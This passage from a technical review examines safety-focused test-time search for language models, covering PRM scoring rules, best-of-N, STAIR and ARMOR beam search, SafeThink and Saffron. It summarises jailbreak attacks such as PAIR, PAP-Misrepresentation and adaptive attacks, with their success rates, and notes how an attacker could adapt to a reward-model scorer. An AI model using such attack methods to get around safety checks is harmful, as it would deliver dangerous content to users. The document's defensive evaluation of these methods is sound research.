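Answer A has one dangerous step followed by harmless ones. The last-step rule ranks it first, and the average ranks it ahead of B. The minimum and the product rank it last, which is the right result if one unsafe step makes the whole answer unsafe. But the product also ranks B above C, although every step of C is better, because C has more scores below 1 to multiply. In safety scoring, this would favour short answers, including most bare refusals.

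The geometric mean, which takes the nth root of the product of n scores, removes this length penalty. It gives 0.46 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.85 for C. *Grounding the Score* (2026) compared it with four other methods for best-of-8 on visual reasoning problems and found it best or nearly best across models and benchmarks. It can still dilute the effect of one bad step in a long answer. An answer with one step at 0.05 and nineteen at 0.95 has a geometric mean of 0.82, well above B's 0.70.

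The right rule also depends on what the PRM learned. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) compared PRMs trained on judgements of individual steps with PRMs trained on how often sampled completions reached the right answer. The minimum and product worked better for PRMs trained on step judgements, while the last score worked better for those trained on completions. A completion-based score is a forecast made from everything written so far, so the last one takes the whole answer into account. Multiplying the forecasts counts the same information repeatedly, and the lowest may be an early one that later steps have made outdated.

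*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports a similar pattern. The minimum worked well in best-of-N, while the last score did poorly for PRMs trained on human step labels and better for PRMs trained on automatically estimated labels. The choice doesn't always matter much. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the last score with the product in best-of-8 for several policy models. Average accuracy was 40.7% against 40.6% for one model, 24.7% against 23.7% for another, and 42.1% under both rules for a third.

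These comparisons measured accuracy on reasoning problems, where a model can correct an early mistake and still get full marks. But if a model gives a user dangerous instructions and then adds a warning, the user still has the instructions. Taking the minimum score over the visible steps therefore seems sensible, provided that each score measures safety. For hidden reasoning, the minimum could be too strict, since it would penalise a model that first misread a request, then recognised the danger and refused.

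STAIR's PRM was trained on search-tree values, so the Qwen researchers' argument supports using its last score. Multiplying its scores is also unreliable because they can be negative, and two bad scores could give a good one. Taking the minimum would require scores from different depths to share a common scale, but Zhang and colleagues compared partial answers only at equal depth, so that part of the training doesn't give them one. The added pairs of complete answers make the final scores comparable. ARMOR has a label for each step, which makes a minimum more natural, but the labels measure accuracy, so a low intent score would count against an answer even if its final text was safe.

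A PRM that scores every step may still behave mostly like an outcome reward model. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that four publicly available maths PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of answers. If an answer is rated by its minimum step score, those answers receive the score of their final step.

### Training a policy for best-of-N

Ordinary reinforcement learning improves the average score of a single answer, which can be the wrong target if best-of-N selection will follow. Suppose one policy always writes answers that score 0.6, while another writes answers that score 0.9 with probability 0.4 and 0.2 otherwise. The first has the higher average, 0.60 compared with 0.48. With best-of-4, the second averages 0.81, because at least one of its four answers scores 0.9 in 87% of cases.

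In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) train the policy to suit the selection procedure that will later choose among its answers. They draw 100 answers to each training prompt from the original model and replace a new answer's reward with its rank among those 100, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). They then train on a transformed version of this rank, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

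For best-of-4, the training reward is e^(10u), where u is the answer's percentile as a fraction. An answer at the 99th percentile then gets about 134 times the reward of a median answer, so training concentrates on producing excellent answers some of the time. Compared with the best competing method, this raised the best-of-4 win rate against the original model by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summarisation.

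In the harmlessness experiment, Balashankar and colleagues trained for the opposite situation, in which an attacker draws N answers and uses the worst. They used the transformation −e^(−10u), which heavily penalises the worst answers and barely distinguishes among those above the median. With N = 4, the worst-of-N win rate was up to 5% higher than the best competing method's. Training on the ranks without a further transformation also improved the single-answer win rate on harmlessness. All the models were PaLM-2 models, including the judge, a larger one that agreed with human preferences on harmlessness about 77% of the time.

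These results support training against repeated attacks, but they don't show that training for best-of-N makes best-of-N safer. Such training could even make single answers less safe. Under e^(10u), the worst answer and a median one both earn less than 1% of the maximum reward, so training does little to steer the policy away from the worst answers. The scorer has to discard them, and anyone who ran the model without it would see them.

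A deployed system may face both kinds of selection. If q is 0.5 and a perfect scorer picks the best of eight answers, the chance of failure is 0.4%. An attacker who can resubmit the prompt 100 times still has about a 32% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer.

### The limits of independent draws

Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, studied whether any method could need fewer samples than best-of-N. Suppose the model gives the best answer with probability p, and the system's average score must be within ε of the best score. No method based on independent draws from the same prompt can guarantee this with fewer than (1 − ε)/p samples, which is 95 for p = 0.01 and ε = 0.05. Best-of-N needs about log(1/ε) times as many, so a better way of choosing among independent draws could save little.

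Their alternative makes the draws depend on one another. The system adds each answer that scores above a threshold to the prompt, so the policy model sees those answers when it writes the next one. Yu and colleagues prove that the minimum number of samples such methods need can be lower if the model behaves like a mixture of different writers. In that case, a good answer in the prompt makes it more likely that the next one comes from a good writer.

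A made-up safety example shows the effect. Suppose 10% of the mixture is a cautious writer who refuses a harmful request 30% of the time and gives a vague, mostly harmless answer 60% of the time. The rest is a compliant writer who refuses 0.1% of the time and is vague 2% of the time. An independent draw is a refusal about 3% of the time. Once the prompt contains one vague answer, the next draw is a refusal about 23% of the time, because the vague answer probably came from the cautious writer.

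The gain depends on the scorer giving partly safe answers some credit. If it labels answers only as safe or unsafe, the system has nothing to add to the prompt until it draws a safe answer, and at that point it doesn't need another. The proof also assumes that the model learned from sequences in which one writer answered the same prompt several times, which greatly simplifies real training data. Feeding answers back can also make later ones less varied. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) cites evidence that reduced exploration is one reason sequential sampling did worse than parallel sampling in some settings.

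## Beam search over reasoning steps in STAIR and ARMOR

Best-of-N finishes every answer it starts, including those that went wrong in the first few lines. Beam search over reasoning steps drops weak answers early and uses the computation to extend better ones. In the standard version, which *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses for maths problems, a round extends each of b partial answers in e ways and keeps the best b of the b × e results. In STAIR, a round adds one titled block of reasoning or the final answer.

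### One round of the search

Zhang and colleagues give a beam width of 2 with 4 successors as an example. For the earlier prompt about a play in which a swindler reads out his email to bank customers, suppose two partial answers have survived the first round. Answer A begins by noting that the scene would contain a usable phishing email, while answer B begins by treating the request as help with dialogue. The scores are invented, and only their differences matter.

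| Partial answer | Candidate next step | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Decline to write the email | 2.3 |
| A | Offer the scene without the email's text | 1.9 |
| A | Discuss fraud in the theatre | 0.8 |
| A | Write the email, since the play is fiction | −1.7 |
| B | Ask whether the email would work outside the play | 1.6 |
| B | Ask where the play is set | 0.5 |
| B | Make the swindler sound convincing | −0.4 |
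| B | Add a bank's name and an urgent deadline | −2.1 |

The system keeps the candidates that scored 2.3 and 1.9. Both continue A, so every later answer will share A's first step, and the search cannot recover if that step misread a real playwright. A beam width of 3 would have kept one continuation of B.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) points out that a PRM in beam search has to rank both continuations of the same partial answer and answers that have nothing in common. Choosing among A's four continuations requires only the first kind of ranking, but preferring A's 1.9 to B's 1.6 requires scores that are comparable across different lines of reasoning. STAIR's training pairs suit this second kind because the members of a pair didn't need to share a beginning. In the maths tests of *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, a scorer trained only on final outcomes remained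 competitive at ranking partial answers. This is mildly encouraging for STAIR, whose step values also come from outcomes.

Each round after the first produces eight new steps. If the first round also produces eight, an answer of n steps requires generating 8n steps, the same as best-of-8. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the two searches as using the same amount of compute.

For the same number of generated steps, beam search should do better than best-of-N when a safe answer needs several sound steps. Suppose it needs two in a row, the policy model writes each one with probability 0.3, and the scorer always recognises them. A complete answer is then safe 9% of the time, and best-of-8 finds a safe one 53% of the time. Beam search finds one 85% of the time, because it can build on a sound first step instead of drawing a new one. But if safety depends on a single step that is sound 9% of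 the time, both methods get eight tries and succeed 53% of the time.

Jailbreak prompts may often be closer to the single-step case. Zhang and colleagues print three STAIR responses. One has a single reasoning step before its refusal, and that step already concludes that the request is unsafe. The others each have two steps before refusing. Answers like these leave few useful choices for beam search.

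### STAIR's results

Zhang and colleagues ran the search with Llama-3.1-8B after all three rounds of preference training. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, with top-k set to 50 and top-p to 0.9. The harmful requests came from StrongREJECT and were modified by two published attacks. PAIR has a language model rewrite the request, and PAP-Misrepresentation disguises it with a misleading account of who is asking or why. GPT-4o scored the answers.

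Best-of-N and beam search each raised the goodness score by about 0.06. The table compares beam search with the training stages before it. Shortfall is how far a score falls below a perfect 1.

| Stage | Goodness | Gain | Share of remaining shortfall removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.4054 | | |
| Fine-tuning on structured reasoning | 0.6536 | 0.2482 | 42% |
| First preference round | 0.6955 | 0.0419 | 12% |
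| Second preference round | 0.7973 | 0.1018 | 33% |
| Third preference round | 0.8798 | 0.0825 | 41% |
| Beam search | 0.9391 | 0.0593 | 49% |

Training raised the score by 0.4744 in total, eight times as much as search. Search still halved the remaining harm, and its gain was comparable to a single preference round's. But search adds computation to every prompt, whereas a training round is run only once. Zhang and colleagues didn't run search with the original model, so the figures don't show whether search could replace any of the training.

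Most of the improvement came on PAIR. Before the search, the model scored 0.7919 on PAIR and 0.9677 on PAP-Misrepresentation. The average of 0.9391 with beam search requires a score of at least 0.878 on PAIR, even if the PAP-Misrepresentation score was perfect. The model already scored 1.0 on the same requests without a jailbreak, so search could not improve that score.

Search also improved helpfulness. The trained model had a win rate of 38.66% on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's. Both search methods raised this by more than 3 percentage points. A scorer that only favoured refusals would have lowered the win rate, so the PRM must have learned something about answer quality as well.

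The STAIR paper's most quoted comparison is with Claude 3.5, a 2024 Anthropic model that had an average goodness score of 0.9359 on the same two attacks. STAIR's 8-billion-parameter model with beam search scored 0.003 higher, which is a negligible lead, and its score came from a search over many candidates. Matching Claude 3.5 with a model of that size was striking in early 2025, but Anthropic has since replaced Claude 3.5.

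The tie between best-of-N and beam search matters more for choosing a method. The experiment supports using this PRM to pick among several answers, but it provides no evidence that scoring them step by step made the final answers safer. This could be because the reasoning is short, as in the printed examples, or because the PRM makes errors on unfinished answers, which would cancel out the advantage of dropping them early.

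### Weaknesses in the STAIR experiment

The horizontal axis of Zhang and colleagues' graphs shows the number of generated steps, relative to a single answer, on a logarithmic scale. It leaves out the PRM's computation, which is substantial because the PRM has 8 billion parameters, as many as the policy model. Even if the PRM processes each new token only once, it uses about as many operations as the policy model used to generate that token. If it has to reprocess the earlier steps in every round, beam search takes more computation than best-of-N, and the graphs don't show the difference.

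Besides producing only one answer, the baseline used greedy decoding (temperature zero), while the searches sampled at random. A fairer baseline would be one answer sampled at a temperature of 0.6. If such answers were less safe than the greedy one, the PRM's selection contributed more than the reported 0.06 suggests, and if they were safer, it contributed less.

Zhang and colleagues ran the search experiments only on the Llama model. They also trained a version of Qwen-2-7B, which reached 0.8486 and so had slightly more room to improve, but they didn't test search on it. Results from one policy model and one scorer are limited evidence for a general claim about safety.

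The scorer's reliance on the policy model's self-ratings is a more serious concern. If a disguised request fools the model into rating harmful instructions as safe, those instructions can earn a higher reward than a refusal. A PRM that learned this ordering would score them above the refusal, and drawing more candidates would then make the user less likely to see the refusal. GPT-4o, which took no part in the self-ratings, judged that answers improved on average, so the PRM must have helped more than it hurt on these prompts. The search may still have made answers worse on some of them. Repeating the search with an unrelated scorer, such as a guard model, would directly test whether the policy model and the PRM share blind spots.

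Zhang and colleagues also didn't measure how search affects over-refusal. They used only the unsafe half of XSTest, and any refusal gets full marks on StrongREJECT. A general habit of refusing would show up on AlpacaEval, but its questions don't specifically target harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The attack prompts were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep rewriting a prompt in response to the system's answers. In tests of STAIR by Zhao and colleagues, such adaptive attacks succeeded much more often than fixed prompts. STAIR's Qwen version, without search, complied with 4.8% of a fixed set of PAIR prompts. Adversarial Reasoning, an adaptive attack, had a 52% success rate against the same model. AutoDAN-Turbo, also adaptive, succeeded on 28% of 50 harmful goals, with up to 150 attempts at each.

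Search should make such attacks harder, since the attacker has to get the policy model to produce an unsafe answer and the PRM to prefer it. But the attacker can also adapt to the PRM, because every returned answer is one the PRM preferred. Neither the STAIR paper nor the ARMOR paper reports an adaptive attack on a system with search, so it is unclear how much protection search adds against a persistent attacker.

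### ARMOR's search

ARMOR's beam search follows the model's fixed sequence of reasoning steps and keeps only one partial answer at each step. The policy model writes m versions of the strategy analysis, and the PRM picks the best. The policy model then writes m versions of the intent analysis from there, and the process repeats through the final answer. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) uses the same procedure on visual reasoning problems and notes that it needs exactly as many samples as best-of-N. With m at 16 and four stages, the policy model writes 64 steps under either method.

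Keeping one answer simplifies scoring because all the candidates in a round share the same earlier steps, so the PRM never compares separate lines of reasoning. But it leaves the search with no alternative if the PRM picks an unsound step. If the PRM picks a sound step 95% of the time, and one unsound step ruins the answer, only 86% of answers remain sound after the three reasoning stages. ARMOR's policy check reduces this loss by catching some of the earlier errors.

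ARMOR's fixed sequence of steps suits step-level search better than STAIR's short, free-form reasoning. Good steps tend to lead to good ones, so choosing well at the first stage improves the candidates at the second. ARMOR's PRM is also suited to this search, having been trained on step-level scores for about 7,000 partial and complete responses. Best-of-N uses much less of that training because it ranks complete responses only by the score of the final answer.

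Zhao and colleagues tested both methods on ExHarm, the prompts from their safety evaluation that were hardest for ARMOR. With supervised fine-tuning but not the later preference training, ARMOR gave safe answers to 74% of them. Safety rose with the number of samples under both beam search and best-of-N, reaching 92% at N = 16, which removes about two thirds of the failures. Zhao and colleagues don't claim an advantage for either method. ARMOR's design gives good reasons to expect beam search to do better, so a clear comparison would have been more informative than another demonstration that selection helps.

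It makes sense to measure improvement on hard prompts, because the finished ARMOR model complied with only 0.2% of harmful prompts on average across eight benchmarks, which leaves search almost nothing to correct. For the same reason, the 18-point gain doesn't carry over to ordinary harmful prompts. Selecting prompts that the model failed on can also exaggerate a gain. ARMOR's test answers were sampled randomly at a temperature of 0.7, so some prompts will have looked hard because of one unlucky sample. If the 74% came from the same answers that Zhao and colleagues used to select the prompts, a second sample would probably have looked safer even without a scorer.

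The PRM was trained on GPT-4o's scores, and GPT-4o also judged whether the models complied in Zhao and colleagues' safety evaluation. If GPT-4o misclassifies a certain kind of harmful answer as safe, the PRM may learn to select that kind, and the evaluation will count it as a success. STAIR's setup is better in this respect because its PRM was trained on the policy model's ratings and a different model judged the results.

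The search results in the two papers aren't comparable. STAIR's 0.9391 is an average on a graded scale, for a Llama model on two published attacks, while ARMOR's 92% is the share of safe answers from a Qwen2.5-7B model on prompts selected for their difficulty. Zhao and colleagues compared ARMOR with STAIR directly, but neither model used search. ARMOR's average failure rate under the two adaptive attacks was 6%, and STAIR's was 40%. That gap reflects the training and the list of known jailbreak strategies in ARMOR's instructions, so it doesn't show which PRM is better at guiding a search.

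### Later work on choosing safe steps

No independent replication of either search appears to have come out by October 2026, although Zhang and colleagues have released STAIR's code, data and models. Most related work from 2026 intervenes in the reasoning in other ways. *SFCoT* (2026) scores each reasoning step for safety and rewrites or cuts the ones that look unsafe. *SafeSpec* (2026) adds a small safety classifier to speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a smaller model draft the text. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) uses beam search, but guides it with the token probabilities of a second, safer language model instead of a PRM.

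Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*. They used models that reason about images as well as text. Training these models to reason had made them less safe. On the Hades benchmark, 69.07% of attacks succeeded against one of them, R1-Onevision, compared with 19.13% against the model it was built from. The researchers sampled up to 20 candidate next steps partway through the model's reasoning on a jailbreak prompt and kept the one that a safety reward model scored highest. This is the same operation as a round of ARMOR's search.

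Ghosal and colleagues tried picking the best of 20 candidate steps on three models, and on all three even the best candidate scored below their safety threshold. The set-up favoured selection, since the same reward model picked the step and scored the result, and the highest score in a sample cannot fall as the sample grows. They conclude that the models almost never write a safe next step once a jailbreak has started to work. If one step in a hundred is safe, 20 candidates will include no safe step 82% of the time. If one in a thousand is safe, that rises to 98%.

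This result is compatible with STAIR's. Zhang and colleagues ran their search on a model that already scored 0.88, so for most prompts the search had plenty of safe steps to choose from. Step-level search seems useful for supplementing safety training but poor at restoring safety once a model has lost that training.

Ghosal and colleagues got better results by changing what the model was likely to write. Their method, SafeThink, scores each reasoning step as it appears. If the score falls below a threshold, SafeThink discards the step and inserts "Wait, think safely" before the model tries again. With this phrase, two candidates were enough to clear the threshold, and R1-Onevision's attack success rate on Hades fell from 69.07% to 5.65%. Ghosal and colleagues chose the phrase using 500 examples from the same four benchmarks on which they tested the method, so it may work less well against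 unfamiliar attacks. Even above the threshold, GPT-4 judged only about 90% of responses to be safe.

When Ghosal and colleagues let SafeThink act only in the first few reasoning steps, at most three steps were enough to reduce the attack success rate to a low level, and the rest of the reasoning then tended to stay safe without further intervention. STAIR and ARMOR sample equally at every stage. A search with the same budget could apply this finding by drawing many more candidates for the opening steps and writing the rest only once, which would also leave fewer rounds in which the PRM could make a mistake.

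## Token-level search and the Saffron reward model

STAIR and ARMOR score an answer once per block of reasoning. Saffron, the method of Qiu and colleagues, scores it at every token, so the search can drop a harmful continuation a word or two after it starts. With an ordinary PRM, scoring every token takes hundreds of calls per answer. Saffron makes fewer calls by using a multifurcation reward model (MRM), which rates every possible next token in one call.

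### The exploration–efficiency dilemma

Qiu and colleagues first tested existing search methods under attack. The attacker fixed the opening of each reply, Llama 3 8B continued it with at most 32 tokens (about two dozen words), and Llama Guard 3 1B scored the answers. The safety rating covered only the added tokens. The requests came from Harmful HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts with matching harmful responses.

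At about 90 TFLOP, best-of-N had an attack success rate of about 0.5, compared with 0.7 for Rebase, a beam search, and 0.8 for DeAL, an MCTS method. Both tree searches had higher attack success rates than best-of-N at every level of compute in the comparison.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the problem to the compute spent on scoring. Suppose the answer so far is s and the search is considering K candidate tokens, a₁ to a_K. A PRM rates one text per call, so finding the best candidate takes K calls, one for each of R(sa₁), …, R(sa_K). Best-of-N calls the scorer only once per finished answer. Qiu and colleagues call the resulting tradeoff the exploration–efficiency dilemma. Looking at more candidates can make answers safer, but the extra scorer calls raise the compute faster than they lower the ASR.

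The amount of extra computation depends on how much work the scorer repeats. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) points out that re-reading the whole text for each of k candidates at each of m positions means processing on the order of km² tokens. A scorer that reads only from left to right can store its earlier results and process just the new token, which reduces this to km. The table estimates the computation for a 32-token answer with ten candidates at each position, using the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token and excluding the prompt.

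| Scoring method | Tokens the scorer processes | Scorer TFLOP | Total TFLOP, including generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reading of the finished answer | 32 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| PRM that re-reads the text for each candidate | 5,280 | 10.56 | 11.07 |
| PRM that stores earlier results | 320 | 0.64 | 1.15 |
| MRM | 32 | 0.06 | 0.58 |

Most of the wasted computation comes from reprocessing the same text, which caching avoids without a new kind of scorer. The MRM then halves the computation that remains. With three candidates per position instead of ten, it would save less than a fifth, so the MRM helps most when many next tokens are plausible under the policy model.

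### One step of the search

Saffron is a form of beam search that keeps N partial answers and extends them one token at a time. For each partial answer, the standard top-p rule first selects candidate next tokens using the policy model's probabilities. A token qualifies if the tokens more likely than it have a total probability below p, which Qiu and colleagues set to 0.8. If the four most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, the first three qualify because the totals ahead of them are 0, 0.50 and 0.75. The fourth does not, because the total ahead of it is 0.90.

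The MRM then reads each partial answer once and returns a vector with one number for every token in the vocabulary. The number for token a is the MRM's prediction of R(sa), the score the PRM would give if a came next. The software pools the qualifying candidates from all N partial answers and keeps the N with the highest predicted scores.

The policy model's probabilities decide only which tokens qualify. After that, a token with a probability of 0.15 is treated the same as one with 0.60, so Saffron can write answers that sampling would almost never produce. If a safe answer begins with five tokens that each have a probability of 0.1, a single draw starts this way once in 100,000 tries, and the samples in best-of-32 would include it at most 0.03% of the time. If all five tokens qualify and the MRM scores them highest, Saffron selects them every time, even with a beam of one. Best-of-N can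 make any kind of answer at most N times as likely, but this limit doesn't apply to token-level search.

The top-p rule also leaves the search only one token to choose from when the policy model gives that token a probability of 0.8 or more, whatever the other tokens' scores. If a jailbroken model gives each of its next few tokens that much probability, it will generate them under Saffron too.

### Training on the tokens that actually came next

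An MRM needs little new machinery. A language model's last layer already produces one number per vocabulary token, which normally becomes that token's probability. Qiu and colleagues keep the layer and train its outputs to mean something else:

M(s) = W·f(s) + b

Here f(s) is the model's internal summary of the text s, W is a fixed matrix, and b is a list of adjustable offsets, one per token. The MRM starts as a copy of Llama Guard 3 1B. Training changes only the offsets and a small set of weights added through low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

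Ideally, each training text would come with the correct score for every plausible next token, but getting those scores would take one PRM call per token, the very cost the MRM is supposed to avoid. Qiu and colleagues use only the token that actually came next in the text. For a text with tokens s₁, s₂, and so on, the loss at position j is

L = (M(s₁…s_{j−1})[s_j] − R(s₁…s_j))²

The square brackets select one entry of the vector. At the third word of the text "Rinse the kettle twice", the MRM takes "Rinse the" as input and predicts a score for each possible next word. If its entry for "kettle" is 2.7 and Llama Guard gives "Rinse the kettle" a score of 3.7, the loss is 1. The entries for "pan" and "sink" have no target, so they don't enter the loss.

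Llama Guard's scores don't change during training, so Qiu and colleagues computed them once and stored them in Safety4M, a dataset of 4 million token-level safety scores for conversations from HH-RLHF. They trained the MRM for one pass through this kind of data, using at most the first 128 tokens of each conversation.

Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 4 million scores come to about 31 per token across all contexts, and far fewer for rare tokens. The MRM can still learn something about rare tokens because every entry depends on the same summary f(s). But the search uses the MRM only to compare continuations of the same text, and training compares two such continuations only when both happen to occur in the data.

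Qiu and colleagues checked the MRM by plotting its predictions against Llama Guard's scores, which ran from −10 to +10. Most predictions were within 1 of the correct value. This is good accuracy overall, but much of the variation must come from the text already written, which is the same for all candidates at a given step. After "vinegar, then add some", an error of 1 probably won't hide the difference between "water" and "bleach". But Llama Guard's scores for words such as "the" and "first" may differ by less than the MRM's error, because these words reveal much less. A better test would measure how often the MRM and Llama Guard choose the same token from the same candidates.

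The 128-token limit could also matter. With short prompts, the jailbreak tests stay within it, but an answer of several hundred tokens would reach positions the MRM was not trained on.

### Blocking unfamiliar tokens

Some vocabulary tokens never occur in the training texts, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the offset b for such a token stays at its initial value. Each loss term involves only the entry for the token that came next, so its derivative with respect to every other token's offset is zero. The MRM still returns a number for the unseen token using this untrained offset, and a search for the highest score could pick the token because that number happens to be high.

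Saffron therefore sets the score of every unseen token to minus infinity, which removes it from the search. Qiu and colleagues call this the conservative exploration constraint, after a similar precaution in reinforcement learning. The constraint is sensible but crude, because it allows a token that occurred only once in training, even though training has barely corrected that token's offset.

It also limits what the system can write. Qiu and colleagues give non-English tokens as an example of unseen tokens. A user who asked a harmless question in Thai might not get an answer in Thai, because the search would block many of the necessary tokens. Training on text in more languages would fix this, but would require a guard model that can score those languages reliably.

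### Sharing work between branches

Language models avoid reprocessing earlier tokens by storing intermediate results for each one in a key–value cache. In beam search, many partial answers often have the same beginning, and a simple implementation stores the cache for that beginning once per answer. Saffron arranges the cache as a prefix tree, or trie, so that answers share cache entries until they diverge.

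If each word is one token, the partial answers "Pour in white vinegar", "Pour in white wine" and "Pour in water" take up 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 entries in separate caches. The tree holds six: "Pour", "in", "white", "vinegar", "wine" and "water". In Qiu and colleagues' general formula, the number of entries in the tree is the total length of the answers minus the length of the beginning that each answer shares with the next in alphabetical order. Here that is 11 − 2 − 3 = 6. A similar formula, with squared lengths, bounds the processing time.

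The tree cache doesn't change which answer wins, only the resources needed to find it. It helps most when answers diverge late. For 32 answers of 32 tokens each that share their first 16 tokens, it cuts the cache from 1,024 entries to 528. Independent samples usually diverge within a few tokens, so best-of-N gains little beyond sharing the prompt. Qiu and colleagues fairly used the same cache for best-of-N in their comparison, but they don't mention using it for Rebase or DeAL, even though tree searches can benefit much more from it. If those two ran without it, their poor results are partly due to the implementation.

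### Earlier scorers that rate every token at once

The central idea of the MRM predates Saffron, although Qiu and colleagues present the MRM as a new type of reward model. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) already distinguishes scorers that need one pass per candidate from "Q-style" scorers, which process the text once and score all next tokens with a linear output layer. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes two Q-style methods, ARM and FaRMA, neither of which appears in Saffron's reference list.

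FaRMA is more similar to Saffron. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) published it about four months earlier, in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. Like Saffron, it reuses the architecture of a language model to score every possible next token. On a summarisation dataset, it averaged 2.99 seconds per generation, compared with 19.4 seconds for existing methods that score candidates one at a time. FaRMA was designed to improve general quality, so Saffron can still be credited with applying the idea to safety.

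FaRMA and Saffron differ in how they use the policy model's probabilities. FaRMA adds a token's log-probability to a multiple of its reward. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.60 and a reward of 2.0, while another has a probability of 0.15 and a reward of 2.1. With equal weights and natural logarithms, the totals are 1.49 and 0.20, so FaRMA favours the first. Saffron would favour the second because its reward is 0.1 higher, but that difference is a tenth of the error that Qiu and colleagues report for many of the MRM's predictions. Over a whole answer, such choices could make the text less natural without making it safer.

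The two methods also train towards different targets. Rashid and colleagues want the value of a partial answer to equal the value of its best continuation:

V(y₁…y_i) = max over the next token of V(y₁…y_{i+1})

If this holds at every position, the value of a partial answer is the score of the best complete answer that can follow from it. In the kettle example, the descaler step would get 0.95 and the vinegar step 0.80, so a search that kept only one branch would still find the best answer.

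Rashid and colleagues prove that ranking partial answers by the average reward of the policy model's own completions, as some earlier methods do, can put them in the wrong order. In their example, one beginning leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so averaging ranks the second beginning higher, although only the first can lead to the best answer.

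For safety, though, the maximum seems a poor target. A refusal can follow almost any beginning, however bad, so nearly every partial answer would have about the same high value, giving the search little basis for choosing between them. An average at least reflects how the policy model usually continues.

Instead of either target, Saffron uses Llama Guard's rating of the text so far as R(sa), regardless of what is likely to follow. If Llama Guard scored the kettle's first steps at 0.90 for vinegar and 0.70 for descaler, a perfectly trained MRM would give the same scores and make the same mistake. The MRM reduces the compute needed for scoring, but it doesn't help the search account for later text.

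### Results at equal compute

For the main comparison, Qiu and colleagues gave every method the average compute of best-of-32. They added a second benchmark, Ai2 Refusals, with 200 dangerous or offensive prompts. The attacker again fixed the opening of each reply. The table shows the ASR.

| Method | HEx-PHI | Ai2 Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 0.897 | 0.660 |
| MCTS (DeAL) | 0.794 | 0.435 |
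| Beam search (Rebase) | 0.758 | 0.415 |
| Best-of-32 | 0.582 | 0.285 |
| Saffron | 0.409 | 0.175 |

Saffron's lead over best-of-32 is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts. The HEx-PHI rates are consistent with a set of 330 prompts, so the lead would be 57 prompts, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.25 in ASR. On Ai2 Refusals, the lead is 22 prompts, and the interval is wider relative to the lead, from about 0.03 to 0.19. Qiu and colleagues report Saffron's compute on Ai2 Refusals as 59.7 TFLOP in the summary they posted with the paper.

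A second experiment varied the beam width N on HEx-PHI.

| Beam width | ASR |
| --- | --- |
| No search | 0.897 |
| 1 | 0.827 |
| 2 | 0.742 |
| 4 | 0.667 |
| 8 | 0.558 |
| 16 | 0.497 |
| 32 | 0.382 |
| 64 | 0.336 |

Each doubling of the search width lowered the attack success rate by 0.05 to 0.12, with an average of about 0.08. A search with a width of 1 always picks the highest-scoring token and keeps no alternatives. It stopped only a few of the attacks, so most of the benefit comes from keeping several branches. This fits the earlier finding by Xie and colleagues that scorers judge short openings poorly.

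Even at a width of 64, a third of the attacks succeeded. If the trend continued in a straight line, the ASR would reach zero at a width of about 1,100, but extrapolating that far is unreliable because such curves tend to flatten once only the hard prompts remain.

Saffron's equal-compute result of 0.409 falls between its results at widths 16 and 32, so one branch of the search seems to use slightly more compute than one best-of-N answer, much as in the rough estimates above. An ordinary beam search with a PRM could run only a smaller number of branches with the same compute.

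Qiu and colleagues also report that Saffron needs about 60 TFLOP to bring the ASR down to around 0.4, while the best of the other methods needs about 190. This threefold reduction in compute is their most practical claim, but it's less certain than the results in the tables because it comes from the curves of the first experiment, which used 32 prompts, a tenth of HEx-PHI. With that sample size, a measured ASR of 0.4 could reflect a true rate from about 0.26 to 0.58. Best-of-N's ASR fell by only about 0.1 as its compute roughly doubled from 90 to 190 TFLOP, so an error of a few prompts could greatly change the estimated reduction.

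The results also don't isolate the effect of the MRM. Saffron differs from Rebase in its scorer, its search rule, its blocked tokens and possibly its cache. The baselines also ran with their designers' suggested settings, and Rebase's designers built it for problem-solving. The obvious missing test is Saffron's search with Llama Guard scoring the candidates one by one, at the same compute. If the MRM works as intended, that version should be about as safe at a given width but use more compute. Without this test, it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from scoring with less compute and how much from choosing tokens instead of whole answers.

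### A measure that depends on an arbitrary limit

To support the claim that more exploration makes the tree searches less efficient, Qiu and colleagues define scaling efficiency as

ScalEff = log(limit / TFLOP) / ASR

The researcher chooses the limit, which is an upper bound on compute. The experiments set it to 500 TFLOP for beam search and 100 TFLOP for MCTS, then varied how many children beam search explores from each partial answer and how many steps MCTS looks ahead. The table repeats those results and recomputes the measure with limits ten times as high.

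| Setting | TFLOP | ASR | ScalEff, published limit | ScalEff, ten times the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam search, 2 children | 122.12 | 0.781 | 1.80 | 4.75 |
| Beam search, 4 children | 319.54 | 0.562 | 0.80 | 4.89 |
| MCTS, no lookahead | 80.70 | 0.906 | 0.24 | 2.78 |
| MCTS, 2 steps of lookahead | 86.92 | 0.875 | 0.16 | 2.79 |

Exploring more looks worse for both beam search and MCTS under the published compute limits, but slightly better under the higher limits. The ranking reverses at roughly 3,800 TFLOP for beam search and 700 TFLOP for MCTS.

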